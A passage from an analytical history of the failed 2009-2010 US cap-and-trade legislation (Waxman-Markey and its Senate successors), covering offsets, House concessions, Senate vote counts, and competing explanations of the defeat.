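The bill let companies use up to 2 billion tonnes of offsets a year, about twice the cut that the 2020 cap required. The sources it covered had emitted about 6.1 billion tonnes in 2005, and the 2020 cap was 5.1 billion. If companies had used all the offsets allowed, they could have emitted 7.1 billion tonnes in 2020, well above the 2005 level. In 2050 they could have emitted 3 billion tonnes, half of the 2005 level instead of the 17 percent in the headline target.

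Neither agency expected companies to reach the limit. In its main scenario, the EPA projected that they would use an average of more than 1 billion tonnes of foreign offsets a year. The CBO expected only about 300 million tonnes from the United States in 2020 and 340 million from abroad, partly because the government would need years to negotiate agreements with the countries hosting the projects.

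The EPA and CBO both found that the bill's cost depended heavily on offsets. The EPA projected an allowance price of $16 in 2020, which would be 89 percent higher without foreign offsets. Delaying foreign offsets by ten years would have raised the price by only 3 percent, so the supply over the whole life of the program mattered much more than the supply at the start. CBO estimated that domestic and foreign offsets together would lower the 2012 price by $35, which implies a price of about $51 without them instead of $16. Supporters' promises of a cheap bill therefore relied on offset projects, most of which did not exist yet.

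The projects also had to meet a condition called additionality, meaning that the cuts would not have happened without the payments. Suppose a landfill sells 100 credits for capturing methane, and a power plant uses them to emit 100 tonnes more than its allowances permit. If the landfill installed the capture equipment because of the credits, its cuts cancel out the plant's extra emissions. If state law already required the equipment, the landfill would have captured the methane anyway, and the trade raises total emissions by 100 tonnes.

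Regulators can't observe what would have happened without the offset payment, so they have to estimate it. The seller and the buyer both gain if the regulator approves the credit, and neither loses if the cut would have happened anyway. Farms are especially hard to judge because a farmer who stopped plowing years ago to save fuel looks much like one who stopped to earn credits. Paying both buys cuts that had already happened, but paying only the second seems unfair to the first, who may start plowing again. Plowing also releases carbon stored in the soil, so resuming it can undo even a genuine cut.

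The bill contained some protections against bad offsets. Companies could use temporary credits but had to replace them when they expired, within five years. From 2018 they would have needed 1.25 foreign credits in place of each allowance, so up to a fifth of the foreign credits could have been worthless without pushing emissions above the cap. Waxman and Markey also expected the allowances set aside for tropical forests to prevent emissions equal to 10 percent of the 2005 US total by 2020, on top of the cap. That would have made up for many bad offsets, though forest protection has its own additionality problem, because someone has to estimate how many trees people would otherwise have cut down. These protections did not satisfy the environmental groups that rejected the bill outright.

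### The deals that got the bill through the House

Rick Boucher, who represented the coalfields of southwestern Virginia, negotiated with Waxman on behalf of coal-state Democrats on the committee. Between the first draft on 31 March and the committee vote on 21 May, the sponsors loosened the 2020 cap and allowed more foreign offsets. The EPA cited these two changes as the main reasons its projected allowance price had fallen. The electricity industry got free allowances equal to 90 percent of its current emissions.

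The bill also offered coal companies money for carbon capture. A charge on electricity from fossil fuels would have raised about $1 billion a year for ten years to pay for early projects. Bonus allowances would then have paid at least the first few plants up to $100 for each tonne they stored. In the EPA's earlier modeling, plants began using capture equipment in 2020 with the subsidy, but nobody built any before 2040 without it. The bill also limited the EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2009).

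Collin Peterson of Minnesota, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, withheld his support until the week of the House vote. Farms were outside the cap, but farmers would pay more for fuel and fertilizer, and they hoped to earn money from offsets. CBO estimated that sellers of domestic offsets would take in $5.5 billion in 2020 and keep about half of it after costs. Peterson got Waxman to put the Department of Agriculture in charge of farm and forest offsets instead of the EPA. As American crops went into fuel, farmers abroad cleared forest and grassland, and Peterson also won a delay of several years before the EPA could attribute the resulting emissions to ethanol.

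The House also added a smaller benefit for agriculture and renewable energy. Section 788, an empty placeholder in the committee's version, became a program in the version that passed, with 0.28 percent of the allowances from 2012 to 2016, worth about $200 million a year at CBO's price for 2012.

Stavins had described the committee bargaining over allowances as benign because it built support for the bill without weakening it. That description fits many of the concessions, including section 788, but not a looser 2020 cap, more foreign offsets, or the transfer of offset rules to a department whose main constituents would be selling the credits. These changes could have increased emissions, and coal and farm-state members wanted them at least as much as they wanted free allowances.

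On the day of the vote, CBO (2009) sent Waxman an estimate that the final text would bring in $873 billion in revenue and require $864 billion in direct spending over ten years. The totals were so large because CBO counted each free allowance as if the government had sold it and given the recipient the cash. Opponents were already arguing about what the bill would cost households.

The bill passed by 219 votes to 212, and both Boucher and Peterson voted for it. Four supporters switching sides would have defeated it. The close result doesn't prove that every concession was necessary, since party leaders often let members from difficult districts vote no once they have enough votes. Even so, 44 Democrats voted no after their colleagues had spent three months adjusting the bill to suit coal and farm districts. Only 211 Democrats voted yes, so the bill would have failed if its eight Republican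 supporters had abstained.

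## How the Senate bill collapsed and whether sixty votes existed

Supporters of Waxman-Markey lost the easiest route through the Senate almost three months before the House voted. On 1 April 2009 Mike Johanns, a Nebraska Republican, offered an amendment to the annual budget resolution that barred the use of reconciliation for cap-and-trade. The Senate adopted it 67–31. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 126* shows that all 41 Republicans and 26 Democrats voted for it. Grist (2009) reported that Barbara Boxer and Sheldon Whitehouse had tried to neutralize the amendment with one of their own, which failed 42–56.

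The vote left senators some room to change their minds. The Washington Times (2009) noted that the vote did not bind the negotiators writing the final budget, and Talking Points Memo's *No Reconciliation for Climate Change Legislation* added that it covered only that year's resolution. Many of the 26 Democrats also objected more to the procedure than to the policy. Bob Casey, Russ Feingold, Amy Klobuchar and Herb Kohl voted with Johanns, and in July a trade newspaper listed all four as certain votes for a climate bill.

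Harry Reid had considered reconciliation in March. Bartosiewicz and Miley, drawing on Pooley's book, report that he raised it with Fred Krupp and Jim Rogers and that they talked him out of it. Their advice fit USCAP's plan to win Republican votes, but it probably made little difference. Reid would have had to persuade most of those 26 Democrats, and Kent Conrad, who chaired the Budget Committee, opposed using the procedure for "major substantive legislation."

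### Boxer's bill

Boxer chaired the Environment and Public Works Committee, which took up climate legislation first. In July 2009 she put off her bill until after the summer recess, because health care had priority and Reid was not pressing her. EDF publicly supported the delay. Bartosiewicz and Miley heard that only two staff members were drafting the bill, while Waxman could call on many people who knew the details.

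The draft, usually called Boxer-Kerry, appeared in late September. It required a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2020, compared with 17 percent in the House bill, and kept the EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases, which many Republicans wanted to remove. Boxer included help for nuclear power, but the committee's Republicans boycotted the vote. On 5 November the Democrats approved the bill 11–1, with Max Baucus of Montana voting against it. Without the support of every Democrat on one of the Senate's friendlier committees, the bill was not going to reach 60 votes on the floor.

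### The Kerry-Graham-Lieberman talks

John Kerry had already started looking for a Republican partner. On 11 October he and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina announced in the *New York Times* that they would work on a bill together, and Joe Lieberman soon joined them. They proposed to trade a cap on emissions for more natural gas, nuclear power and offshore oil drilling, which Republicans wanted. A senior White House official had outlined much the same bargain in March.

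The three senators planned to skip the committees and go straight to the floor. Danielle Rosengarten Vogel, a Lieberman aide who helped draft the bill, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that Reid had agreed to this. This route was faster but less secure, because the committees with jurisdiction could still rewrite whatever the three had promised to individual senators.

Ryan Lizza wrote the best-known account of these talks for *The New Yorker* in October 2010. According to The Week's summary, *How Washington politics killed the climate bill*, the senators spent months trying to recruit Republicans and then turned to the industries that backed those Republicans. They offered the oil industry new drilling areas and negotiated a carbon fee that oil companies and refiners were willing to pay. Nuclear companies would have received federal support. For electric utilities and other large emitters, the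 bill would have overridden state and EPA regulation of carbon under the Clean Air Act, going further than the House bill did.

The senators put together a coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, major oil companies, the electricity lobby and the gas investor T. Boone Pickens, but no other Republican senator joined Graham.

USCAP's strategy had depended on business support bringing Republican votes. Kerry, Graham and Lieberman assembled broader business support than USCAP ever had, including from the Chamber, but it brought no Republican votes. The test was incomplete, because the talks ended before the planned launch, when these groups would have had to publicly support a finished bill. But the senators had already been negotiating for about half a year.

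### What the drilling announcement gave away

About a month before the launch, Obama announced that he would open new coastal waters to oil drilling. Graham was furious, because he had been offering other Republicans more drilling in exchange for accepting a cap, and they no longer needed to accept one to get it. Lizza counts this as the administration's third mistake of this kind, after it made concessions on nuclear power and on delaying EPA regulation without asking for anything in return.

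The announcement weakened Graham's position. It is less clear that it lost him any votes, because he had been offering drilling since October and had not recruited a single colleague with it. He could still offer to put drilling into law, which a later president would have found harder to reverse than an administrative decision. He had less to offer than before, though, and the people he was trying to persuade could now wait to see what else the White House would do without asking for their support in return.

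### Graham leaves

Graham had warned Kerry and Lieberman from the start that they should get as far as possible before Fox News noticed them, because its hosts would call the bill "cap-and-tax" and that would hurt him in South Carolina. On 15 April 2010 he nearly quit over a White House leak to Fox that he wanted a "gas tax," which referred to the fee on refiners. The "gas tax" label was hostile but had some basis, since refiners would have passed at least some of the fee on to drivers.

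Five days later the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. On 22 April Reid announced that he would take up immigration reform before the climate bill, and Graham withdrew within days. Lieberman, an observant Jew, broke the Sabbath to call Graham, and Kerry flew back from Massachusetts, but neither could change his mind.

Bartosiewicz and Miley treat the immigration announcement as the last straw for a senator already unhappy with the Democratic leaders. Lizza puts more weight on a second decision by Reid, his refusal to back Graham on the refiners' fee. Skocpol calls Graham's complaint about immigration a pretext and thinks he was frightened of his own party, whose conservative voters were threatening to remove senators who compromised. Her account is fairly compatible with Lizza's, since without Reid's support Graham would have been left defending what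 Fox called a gas tax more or less on his own.

The participants also disagree about whether Reid did enough to pass the bill. Vogel says Reid had promised to bring it to the floor. Chris Miller, Reid's energy adviser, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that Reid supported the bill but that the environmental groups never found the Republican votes he needed to make a case for it. Rahm Emanuel, who had been Obama's chief of staff during the talks, made the same complaint more crudely at a meeting of donors in 2011. He said the groups had told the president they had five Republicans when they had none.

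### The last attempts

Kerry and Lieberman went ahead in May with a 987-page draft called the American Power Act. It kept the House bill's targets for 2020 and 2050. It also included a large expansion of offshore drilling, and by then the damaged well was putting about 60,000 barrels of oil a day into the Gulf. The spill made the drilling provision, the bill's main attraction for conservatives, an embarrassment for its sponsors, though some environmentalists had hoped the spill would help them.

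No Republican endorsed the draft. Kerry and Lieberman then tried a bill to cap emissions from electric utilities alone, and Obama spent ninety minutes with a group of senators on 29 June arguing for a price on carbon. Neither effort produced enough votes, and on 22 July Senate Democrats announced that they were giving up before the summer recess. The Biobased Industry Center, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the leadership was several votes short of 60.

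### The case that no strategy would have worked

*The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, read Lizza's article as an account of bad negotiating over a bill that only "a miracle" could have passed. The magazine's subtitle, by contrast, blamed the Senate and the White House for missing their best chance. If Graham could take part only until Fox noticed, the talks were bound to fail, because no one could move a bill of that size through the Senate in secret.

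Health care reform passed the Senate in December 2009 with the votes of all 60 members of the Democratic caucus and no Republicans. Climate legislation could not pass that way because its sponsors needed a Republican to replace each coal-state or oil-state Democrat they lost, and Republican leaders were asking their members to oppose everything Obama proposed.

Skocpol's broader evidence comes from the League of Conservation Voters, which scores every legislator from 0 to 100 each year by how often they side with the League on environmental votes it selects as important. She averaged the scores for each party across the House and Senate. The Democratic average exceeded the Republican average by 24 points in 1970, 29 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. The Republican average has not exceeded 30 since 1990.

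Voters were much less divided by party than Congress was. From the mid-1990s to 2006, Democrats and Republicans in Gallup's polls differed by only 10 to 15 points on whether the country spent too little on the environment. So a Republican senator who voted against a cap was not simply following ordinary Republican opinion, and a campaign to persuade the general public might not have changed his vote. Congressional staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley they doubted any amount of public support would have changed the result.

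The party gap is good evidence about the typical Republican, but a climate bill needed only a few atypical ones. More than three-quarters of the gap's growth since 1990 had happened by 2000, yet six Republicans voted for cap-and-trade in 2003 and seven voted for cloture in 2008. The 2010 figure also reflects the fight it is supposed to explain. McCain's record is better evidence than the averages on whether sixty votes existed. In 2009, after his presidential campaign, he scored lower than his party's leaders in Congress.

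In another discouraging vote in the spring of 2009, the Senate adopted, 89 to 8, an amendment from John Thune opposing climate legislation that would raise electricity or gasoline prices. *The New Byrd-Hagel* (2009), from the conservative National Center for Public Policy Research, argued that because cap-and-trade would raise both, the Senate had in effect rejected it. That reads too much into a symbolic vote that supporters of a cap could join without giving anything up. They could say that free allowances would hold down electricity rates, an approach the House bill later tried. Higher gasoline prices were harder to explain away, as the trouble over the refiners' fee showed a year later.

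### What the vote counts show

*Environment & Energy Daily*, a trade newspaper, interviewed senators, party sources and lobbyists and sorted all 100 senators by how they were likely to vote. Its list of 16 July 2009, reprinted in Global Warming is Real's *The “60 Vote Climb”* (2009), had 35 senators as yes, 9 as probably yes, 21 as on the fence, 13 as probably no and 22 as no. The New Republic's *Tallying Up The Climate Bill Fence-Sitters* gave the figures for that autumn, and CleanTechnica's *The Key Votes We Need to Pass the Climate Bill* (2010) gave the figures for the Kerry-Lieberman draft.

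| Count | Yes or probably yes | On the fence | Fence-sitters needed for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 44 | 21 | 16 |
| Autumn 2009 | 43 | 24 | 17 |
| May 2010 | 37 | 31 | 23 |

Supporters often described a count like this as a path to 60, because 44 and 21 make 65. But they had to win 16 of the 21 senators who were undecided in July and keep all 44 others. If each undecided vote had been a coin toss, the chance of winning at least 16 would have been a little over 1 percent. If each senator had instead had a 75 percent chance of voting yes, it would have been 57 percent.

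Senators' votes are correlated, so a large swing was more likely than this calculation suggests. A concession on coal, for example, might have brought in five Democrats together, though it could also have driven others away. In July 2009 the newspaper had listed Bill Nelson of Florida and both New Jersey senators, Frank Lautenberg and Robert Menendez, as yes votes. By May 2010 all three were on the fence. Nelson had never supported offshore drilling, and the bill now proposed a good deal of it. The concessions meant for Republicans were probably losing the bill Democratic votes.

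The statistician Nate Silver used a model and reached a somewhat more hopeful estimate. Plumer's *Are There 60 Votes In The Senate For A Climate Bill?* reports that the model gave 52 senators a better than even chance of voting yes and counted between 62 and 66 as possible yes votes. Silver expected sponsors to need further compromises, some to satisfy a single senator. By his count, a bill had a Senate majority in 2009, and the obstacle was the filibuster.

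The vote counts do not support the claim in The Week's summary that the country was on the cusp of a climate law in April 2010. Even in July 2009, supporters numbered 44, 16 short of 60. Graham's departure cannot explain the later drop to 37, because both 2009 counts listed him as undecided.

### Were several Republicans winnable?

The best evidence against the structural view comes from autumn 2009. The New Republic counted Maine Republicans Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins among the likely yes votes and listed seven more Republicans as undecided: Graham, McCain, Lisa Murkowski, George Voinovich, Richard Lugar, Judd Gregg and George LeMieux. Murkowski publicly praised the Kerry-Graham plan, which Grist took as a sign that the bill would win several Republican votes.

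In July the newspaper had rated three Democrats as probable no votes: Robert Byrd, Mary Landrieu and Ben Nelson. If every other member of the caucus had voted for cloture, the sponsors would have needed three Republicans, or four after Scott Brown won the Massachusetts seat in January 2010. Nine Republicans were at least willing to discuss a bill, so winning three or four of them seems possible.

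They were hard to count as likely votes because "on the fence" meant something different for each of them. McCain had come close to introducing a bill with Lieberman in February 2009 but dropped out when he faced a difficult primary. Voinovich wanted something far weaker than the House bill, according to Plumer. Collins did support a cap, but in December she introduced her own bill with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, which would have auctioned every allowance and returned most of the money to the public. The three senators thought they might win Lugar's support, but they did not. A senator could stay on a list of undecided votes without political risk by speaking favorably of nuclear power.

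Murkowski moved furthest against regulating emissions. In June 2010 she forced a vote on a resolution to overturn the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and gave the agency its basis for regulating them. The resolution needed only a simple majority and failed 47–53. The American Institute of Physics' *Quotes From the Senate Floor* (2010) reports that six Democrats voted for it and no Republican voted against it.

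Inside Climate News' *Murkowski's Bid to Repeal Science and Block EPA Fails in U.S. Senate* quotes climate advocates who claimed that the defeat of Murkowski's resolution opened a path to 60 votes for a climate bill. The vote count gives little support for that claim. All 53 votes against the resolution came from the Democratic caucus, and if the six Democrats who voted for it had also opposed cloture on a climate bill, the bill's sponsors would have needed seven Republicans.

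However, the vote does not prove that all 41 Republicans would have opposed any bill. *Murkowski Resolution defeated* (Rasch, 2010) quotes the consulting firm ClearView Energy Partners making this point. Collins, for example, voted to strip the EPA of its authority six months after introducing her own cap. A senator could reasonably want Congress, rather than the agency, to limit emissions.

Grist (2010) objected to the structural view on different grounds. It argued that the often-repeated claim that the bill "never had a chance" let the senators off too easily, because they could have decided differently. That is right as a judgment of the senators, but it does not address the structural view's claim about what an environmental group could have done to change their decisions. Lugar was free to vote yes, but nothing that Kerry, Graham or EDF had to offer seems to have persuaded him to.

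The sponsors may have had one narrower path, because a senator could vote to end debate and then vote against the bill. They needed 60 votes for cloture but only 50, plus the vice president's, for passage. The New Republic noted that Sherrod Brown and Arlen Specter, who had become a Democrat in 2009, had promised not to join a filibuster however they voted on the bill. If every Democrat had made the same promise in autumn 2009, the votes of six of July's 21 fence-sitters would have been enough to pass a bill.

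Nine of the ten Democrats who wrote to Boxer in 2008 had split their votes in this way, but it had done them little political harm because George W. Bush was still president and opposed the bill. In 2009 a vote for cloture would have meant a vote for a law, and opponents at home would have treated it as one. Landrieu and Ben Nelson would have been hard to persuade. This route also depended on a 60-member caucus, which the Democrats had only until Brown took his seat. Reid spent those months holding the caucus together for health care.

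## The view that the White House failed a sound plan

When Skocpol interviewed environmentalists in Washington about the defeat, many told her the bill would have passed if Obama had put it ahead of health care or fought harder for it in the Senate. People who say this usually defend USCAP's plan as well, arguing that the coalition got a bill through the House and the president then let it die.

### The defense of the inside strategy

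Eric Pooley, who had by then joined EDF, made the fullest version of this case in *Why the Climate Bill Failed*, his 2013 reply to Skocpol in Grist. He credits USCAP with breaking "corporate America's de facto veto over climate legislation" and calls it the biggest reason the House passed Waxman-Markey, the first economy-wide cap to pass either chamber.

Pooley says the groups always knew that an alliance with business was "necessary but not sufficient." They also recruited unions, religious groups and veterans, but none of these alliances became as strong as USCAP, and some environmental groups with large memberships stayed out because they did not like the bill. He concludes that the problem was "execution, not strategy." He also thinks the groups had no time to build a popular movement first, because the favorable conditions of early 2009 would not last.

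He had been more critical of the strategy in July 2010, when he was still a journalist. In Resilience's *In wreckage of climate bill, some clues for moving forward* (2010), he listed the groups' overly ambitious strategy as one cause of the defeat, along with Obama's lack of political courage and Republican intransigence.

Health care reform gives the defenders some support. Its backers also negotiated with companies, and they won, so it is hard to fault USCAP simply for negotiating. Time pointed out in 2013 that the White House made secret deals with the drug and insurance industries and then gave wavering senators what they asked for. Ben Nelson got money for Nebraska's hospitals, Mary Landrieu got money for Louisiana, and Joe Lieberman got a promise that the law would not create a public insurance plan.

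But the White House also bargained with senators. Dan Lashof, who directed NRDC's climate center, thought the climate campaign had never done enough of this. In Grist's *Lessons from Senate Climate Fail* (2010), published six days after Reid gave up, he wrote that support from trade associations "did not translate into broader support by U.S. senators." Lashof put most of the blame on Republican leaders and said he did not know whether different tactics would have changed the result. He sounded more confident a few weeks later, when Earth Equity News (2010) quoted him as saying that the groups "ran a very effective, well-coordinated effort" and lost to politics beyond their control.

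### The complaints about Obama

The groups complained mainly that the president stayed out of the Senate fight. Smart Climate Policy's *Atlantic Examines How Climate Legislation Failed in Senate* (2010) reports that EDF's Tony Kreindler called Obama's lack of engagement self-evident. Tim Dickinson wrote in *Rolling Stone* that the president had made "no concrete demands of the Senate" and had left the bill to Reid, according to Earth Institute's *The Policy Buffet, Part 4* (2010).

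Joseph Romm, a climate blogger at the Center for American Progress, a Democratic think tank, drew up the longest list of Obama's mistakes in his reply to Skocpol in Grist. It includes putting health care first, taking a year over it, and never giving a major national speech on climate change. Romm also thinks the White House should have made clear that the Senate would vote on the climate bill no matter what. Democratic senators knew a health care vote was coming, so they had good reason to negotiate the best terms for their states. On climate, they could tell reporters that the bill couldn't get 60 votes. A Republican considering supporting it would then conclude that he was risking his career for a bill that might never get a vote.

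Romm gives Obama less of the blame than his list suggests. He assigns 60 percent to the bill's opponents, 30 percent to the media and 5 percent to centrists who wanted smaller measures. Most of the remaining 5 percent goes to Obama, and the rest to the environmental groups and everyone else who wanted a bill. Romm is more interested in which decisions supporters could have made differently, and he thinks the most important was the decision not to use reconciliation.

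Lashof traces the loss of reconciliation to Obama's first budget, released on 26 February 2009. The budget included $645 billion in expected revenue from auctioning allowances between 2012 and 2019. Opponents called this a tax that would move money from the industrial Midwest to the coasts, and the White House had not prepared Midwestern Democrats to answer them. Five weeks later, the Senate voted to bar the use of reconciliation for cap-and-trade. Lashof concedes that regional divisions among Democrats might have produced the same vote anyway.

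The White House did not fight for the procedure. Emanuel said that using it for a cap would be "a bridge too far," although the administration backed it for health care. But Krupp and Rogers had already advised Reid against it. According to Pooley's book, which Romm quotes, Rogers saw the 60-vote threshold as "his insurance that the bill would meet his specifications." He had a commercial reason to oppose the procedure, because a bill that needed only Democratic votes could have given Duke much less. If Romm is right that not using the procedure was the biggest mistake, Krupp and Rogers, both USCAP leaders, share responsibility for it.

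In *Learning from the Cap-and-Trade Debate*, Skocpol replied that there was "no evidence" for Romm's claim that the Senate had 51 votes. This slightly overstates the case, because Nate Silver's model had given 52 senators a better than even chance of voting yes. Her better argument is that more than two dozen Democrats voted to rule reconciliation out. Some of them would have voted for a cap but did not want to cast the deciding vote, and the filibuster let them avoid doing so. Democrats did pass a climate law through reconciliation in 2022, on a party-line vote, according to History News Network. But that law subsidized clean energy instead of capping emissions, so coal-state senators had much less to fear.

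### Why health care went first

During the campaign Obama had ranked energy above health care, according to Daily Kos (2010). In office he reversed the order, for reasons that seemed good at the time. Lashof recalls that health reform was popular, affected voters personally and looked likely to unite Democrats from every region, which a cap could not do. The economic stimulus had also just used up some of Obama's political capital, the popularity and goodwill a president draws on when he asks legislators for difficult votes. White House officials told the environmental groups that a quick success on health care would restore it.

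The plan depended on passing health care reform quickly. Leading members of Congress told the White House that they could reasonably expect to pass it by August 2009, according to *The New York Review of Books*. Obama signed the law on 23 March 2010, seven months late (Skocpol and Jacobs, *Hard-Fought Legacy*). By then, Lashof writes, the fight had drained the political capital it was supposed to restore. Financial reform came next, and the groups waited for that too. Lashof came to think they had been too patient and should have demanded action before the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009.

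None of Obama's senior advisers combined influence with a strong commitment to the climate bill. Democracy Astray's *As the World Burns* (2011), a repost of Lizza's article, describes a meeting at which Kerry, Graham and Lieberman asked for the White House's full support. Carol Browner, Obama's energy and climate adviser, cared a great deal about the bill but had little influence. David Axelrod, his political adviser, had influence but no particular commitment to the bill. Emanuel mainly wanted to win, and he told the senators that the White House would not put much into a bill without 60 votes.

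In March 2010 Emanuel called Reid's office and suggested dropping cap-and-trade for a modest bill on electric utilities, according to The American Prospect. The three senators were still trying to recruit Republicans for the larger bill, and a Republican who heard about the call would have had little reason to commit to it.

### How the order of the two bills could matter

The MIT political scientist Judith Layzer notes in *Cold Front*, her study of Obama's energy agenda, that action on climate "grinds to a halt" after Boxer's committee voted on 5 November, because the Senate had turned to health care. It did not finish that work until Christmas Eve.

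The delay also pushed the climate vote closer to the November 2010 election. By that spring, Democrats from conservative states had voted for the stimulus and the health care law, and both votes had made them targets. Voting for a cap would have given their opponents a third vote to attack. A senator who might have taken that risk in the autumn of 2009 had good reason to refuse by May 2010. *Learning from past climate policy failures* shows that traders in a prediction market saw the bill's chances declining from the summer of 2009 on, though their prices do not measure how much of the decline was due to health care.

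The order mattered most clearly when Scott Brown's victory on 19 January 2010 deprived Democrats of their sixtieth vote on both bills. Health care had already passed the Senate, so the House could make the Senate's bill law by passing it unchanged. It did so on 21 March by 219 votes to 212, the same margin as for Waxman-Markey. Congress then made the changes House Democrats wanted in a separate reconciliation bill, which passed the Senate 56–43. The climate bill had passed only the House, so it still needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats had no reconciliation bill they could use for it.

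### Skocpol's rebuttal

Skocpol found it "surreal" to listen to the complaints about Obama, because she had heard the same ones from people who worked on health care, some of them while they were winning. They too said that he was passive, left everything to congressional committees and should have pushed lawmakers to agree.

Skocpol thinks the White House followed a deliberate method on both bills. It arranged meetings and encouraged quiet bargains, but kept Obama out of the negotiations until a majority was nearly in place. It then used him to win the last few votes. Health reformers waited until 22 February 2010 for his first specific proposal, and even then, she writes, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had to push him into the final round.

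The White House made this kind of effort for the climate bill first. In Layzer's chronology, Browner arranged meetings with House members in June 2009 and Emanuel lobbied first-term Democrats. On the day before the vote, Obama spoke in the Rose Garden, telephoned members and tried to persuade undecided ones at a White House luau that evening. An aide to Markey told Pooley that the bill "would not have passed without the White House."

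Skocpol also rejects the idea that Congress could manage only one large reform at a time. She says climate legislation moved faster than health care in 2009, but the dates in the two chronologies show this only for the House.

| Stage | Climate | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| House bill or draft made public | 31 March 2009 | 14 July 2009 |
| House passes a bill | 26 June 2009 | 7 November 2009 |
| First Senate committee approves a bill | 5 November 2009 | 15 July 2009 |
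| Senate passes a bill | Never | 24 December 2009 |

The first Senate committee vote on health care came almost four months before the first on the climate bill, which never caught up. The speed of the House bill does not rebut the defenders' complaint, which is about the Senate.

The president's effort was uneven in the same way. Obama addressed a joint session of Congress on health care in September 2009 but never did so for the climate bill. In October, when critics accused him of using too little political capital on climate, the White House replied that officials had met with more than half the senators and held over fifty energy events in twenty-four states. But Layzer records no effort for the Senate bill comparable to the push for House votes in June. The American Prospect's account also casts some doubt on Skocpol's claim of a single method. It reports that advisers who wanted to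 work closely with Congress prevailed on health care, while Axelrod's side, which wanted more distance, had the upper hand by the time the Senate took up cap-and-trade.

### Could the president have won Republican votes?

Skocpol replies that the bill failed for lack of Republican votes, not White House effort, since Obama could pass health care by holding his own party together but could not pass a cap that way. When climate advocates asked Emanuel to involve the president more, he told them "to get me some Republicans," and they could not. Skocpol does not believe Obama would have been more persuasive with Republican senators than Krupp, who had won some of their votes before.

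Romm called it absurd to rank Krupp, the head of a medium-sized environmental group, above the president as a persuader. A president can offer a senator more than Krupp can, but by 2009 Obama's support could also be a liability. The Republican senator George Voinovich, whom vote counters had listed as undecided that autumn, later told Time, "If Obama was for it, we had to be against it." If most of his Republican colleagues agreed, a national speech by Obama would have made their votes harder to get.

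The Republican environmentalists DiPeso and David Jenkins took the opposite view, saying in Inside Climate News' *Are Moderate Republicans & Obama’s Leadership Keys to Federal Climate Law?* that moderates would not defy their own leaders until they saw a sound bill with firm backing from the president. On that view, the White House and the moderates were waiting for each other, because Emanuel would not commit Obama until Republicans had come forward to support the bill.

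The House vote gives DiPeso and Jenkins some support, since Browner courted centrist Republicans the day before and eight Republicans voted yes. The evidence from the Senate fits Voinovich's view better. Lugar, Murkowski and McCain had months to say what they wanted in return for their votes, and offers on drilling and nuclear power did not win them over. An early, visible commitment from Obama might have won one or two of them, but it seems unlikely to have won as many as the bill needed.

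### The recession

Layzer's full title, *Cold Front: How the Recession Stalled Obama's Clean Energy Agenda*, attributes the failure to the recession. The same environmentalists who blamed Obama often told Skocpol that the recession had made a cap impossible. Skocpol points out that these explanations conflict. If no cap could pass in a recession, Obama's failure to fight for one made no difference, and the groups should not have tried in 2009.

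Skocpol does not accept the recession as a sufficient explanation either, because health care passed in the same economy. That comparison proves less than she suggests, because the recession could have helped a bill that promised insurance to people afraid of losing their jobs while hurting one that would raise the price of energy. Romm's own think tank, the Center for American Progress, published an explanation quite different from his. *Anatomy of a Senate Climate Bill Death* blames the recession, united opposition in the Senate, and heavy spending by energy companies.

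However, the House passed a cap-and-trade bill during the recession, and Congress also funded clean energy. The stimulus that Obama signed in February 2009 contained about $80 billion for energy. Senators could support clean energy in a recession when it meant spending money in their states, but a cap would have raised costs there.

### What a climate-first calendar would have needed

If Reid had taken up the climate bill as soon as the House passed it, he would have had almost seven months before Brown's election, but no Senate bill to bring to the floor, because Boxer's draft did not appear until late September. To match the pace of the health care bill, her committee would have had to vote in July. Democratic leaders would therefore have had to give her more staff and a deadline in the spring, while the House was still writing its own bill.

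Reid would then have needed 60 votes. The July count listed 44 senators as yes or probably yes. It listed three Democrats as probable no votes, and the White House secured the support of two of them, Nelson and Landrieu, for health care with money for their states. It might have tried the same with a cap. But Nelson and Landrieu could take that money for a health bill they were otherwise willing to support, and Time doubts that any deal would have brought the coal and oil Democrats around to a cap. Reid would have needed a Republican vote to make up for each Democrat who refused, during a summer when the climate bill would have been the Tea Party protesters' main target.

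Even if the Senate had passed a bill, the House would have had to vote again. House Democrats, who had passed their own bill by only seven votes, would have had to accept the Senate's bill unchanged, including the concessions that had won over its last few supporters, or negotiate a compromise that would again need 60 votes in the Senate.

The White House did delay the bill, and the months it spent on health care were the only ones in which Democrats held 60 Senate seats. Supporters would have had a better chance in those months than in the spring of 2010, but they would still have started 16 votes short. Neither Pooley nor Romm identifies the senators who would have cast those votes.

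## The view that the bill was not worth passing

Some environmentalists wanted Waxman-Markey to fail. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth asked the House to reject it. James Hansen, the NASA climate scientist who had been warning about global warming since the 1980s, called the bill "less than worthless." These critics agreed that it would do too little but disagreed about what should replace it.

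### The environmental groups' objections

The sponsors described their 2020 target as a 17 percent cut from 2005 levels, when emissions were near their peak. Damon Moglen, who ran Greenpeace's climate campaign, measured the cut from 1990, the usual baseline in international talks. In *Why Greenpeace Can't Support Waxman-Markey* he put it at less than 4 to 7 percent and said leading scientists wanted 25 to 40 percent. Friends of the Earth's *House Green Economy Bill Falls Short* (2009) called for at least 40 percent, all of it within the United States.

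The groups also thought offsets would postpone domestic emissions cuts. A coalition statement in River Resource Hub's *Offsets in Climate Bill Undermine Clean Energy, Green Jobs* warned that emissions could rise until 2026, and Friends of the Earth expected no required cuts until 2030. These dates depended largely on companies using most of the offsets they were allowed, which neither the EPA nor CBO expected.

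The critics thought the bill was worse than no bill because it would do harm as well as being weak. It took away some of the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. The Center for Biological Diversity said this put "all our eggs in one precarious basket," as quoted in The Nation's *Friends of the Earth Score Energy Bill as “Step Backward”*. On the day the bill passed the House, Friends of the Earth's president, Brent Blackwelder, predicted in *Flawed Climate and Energy Bill Passes House* (2009) that free allowances would strengthen the industries most likely to block further progress.

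### Hansen's fee and the replies to him

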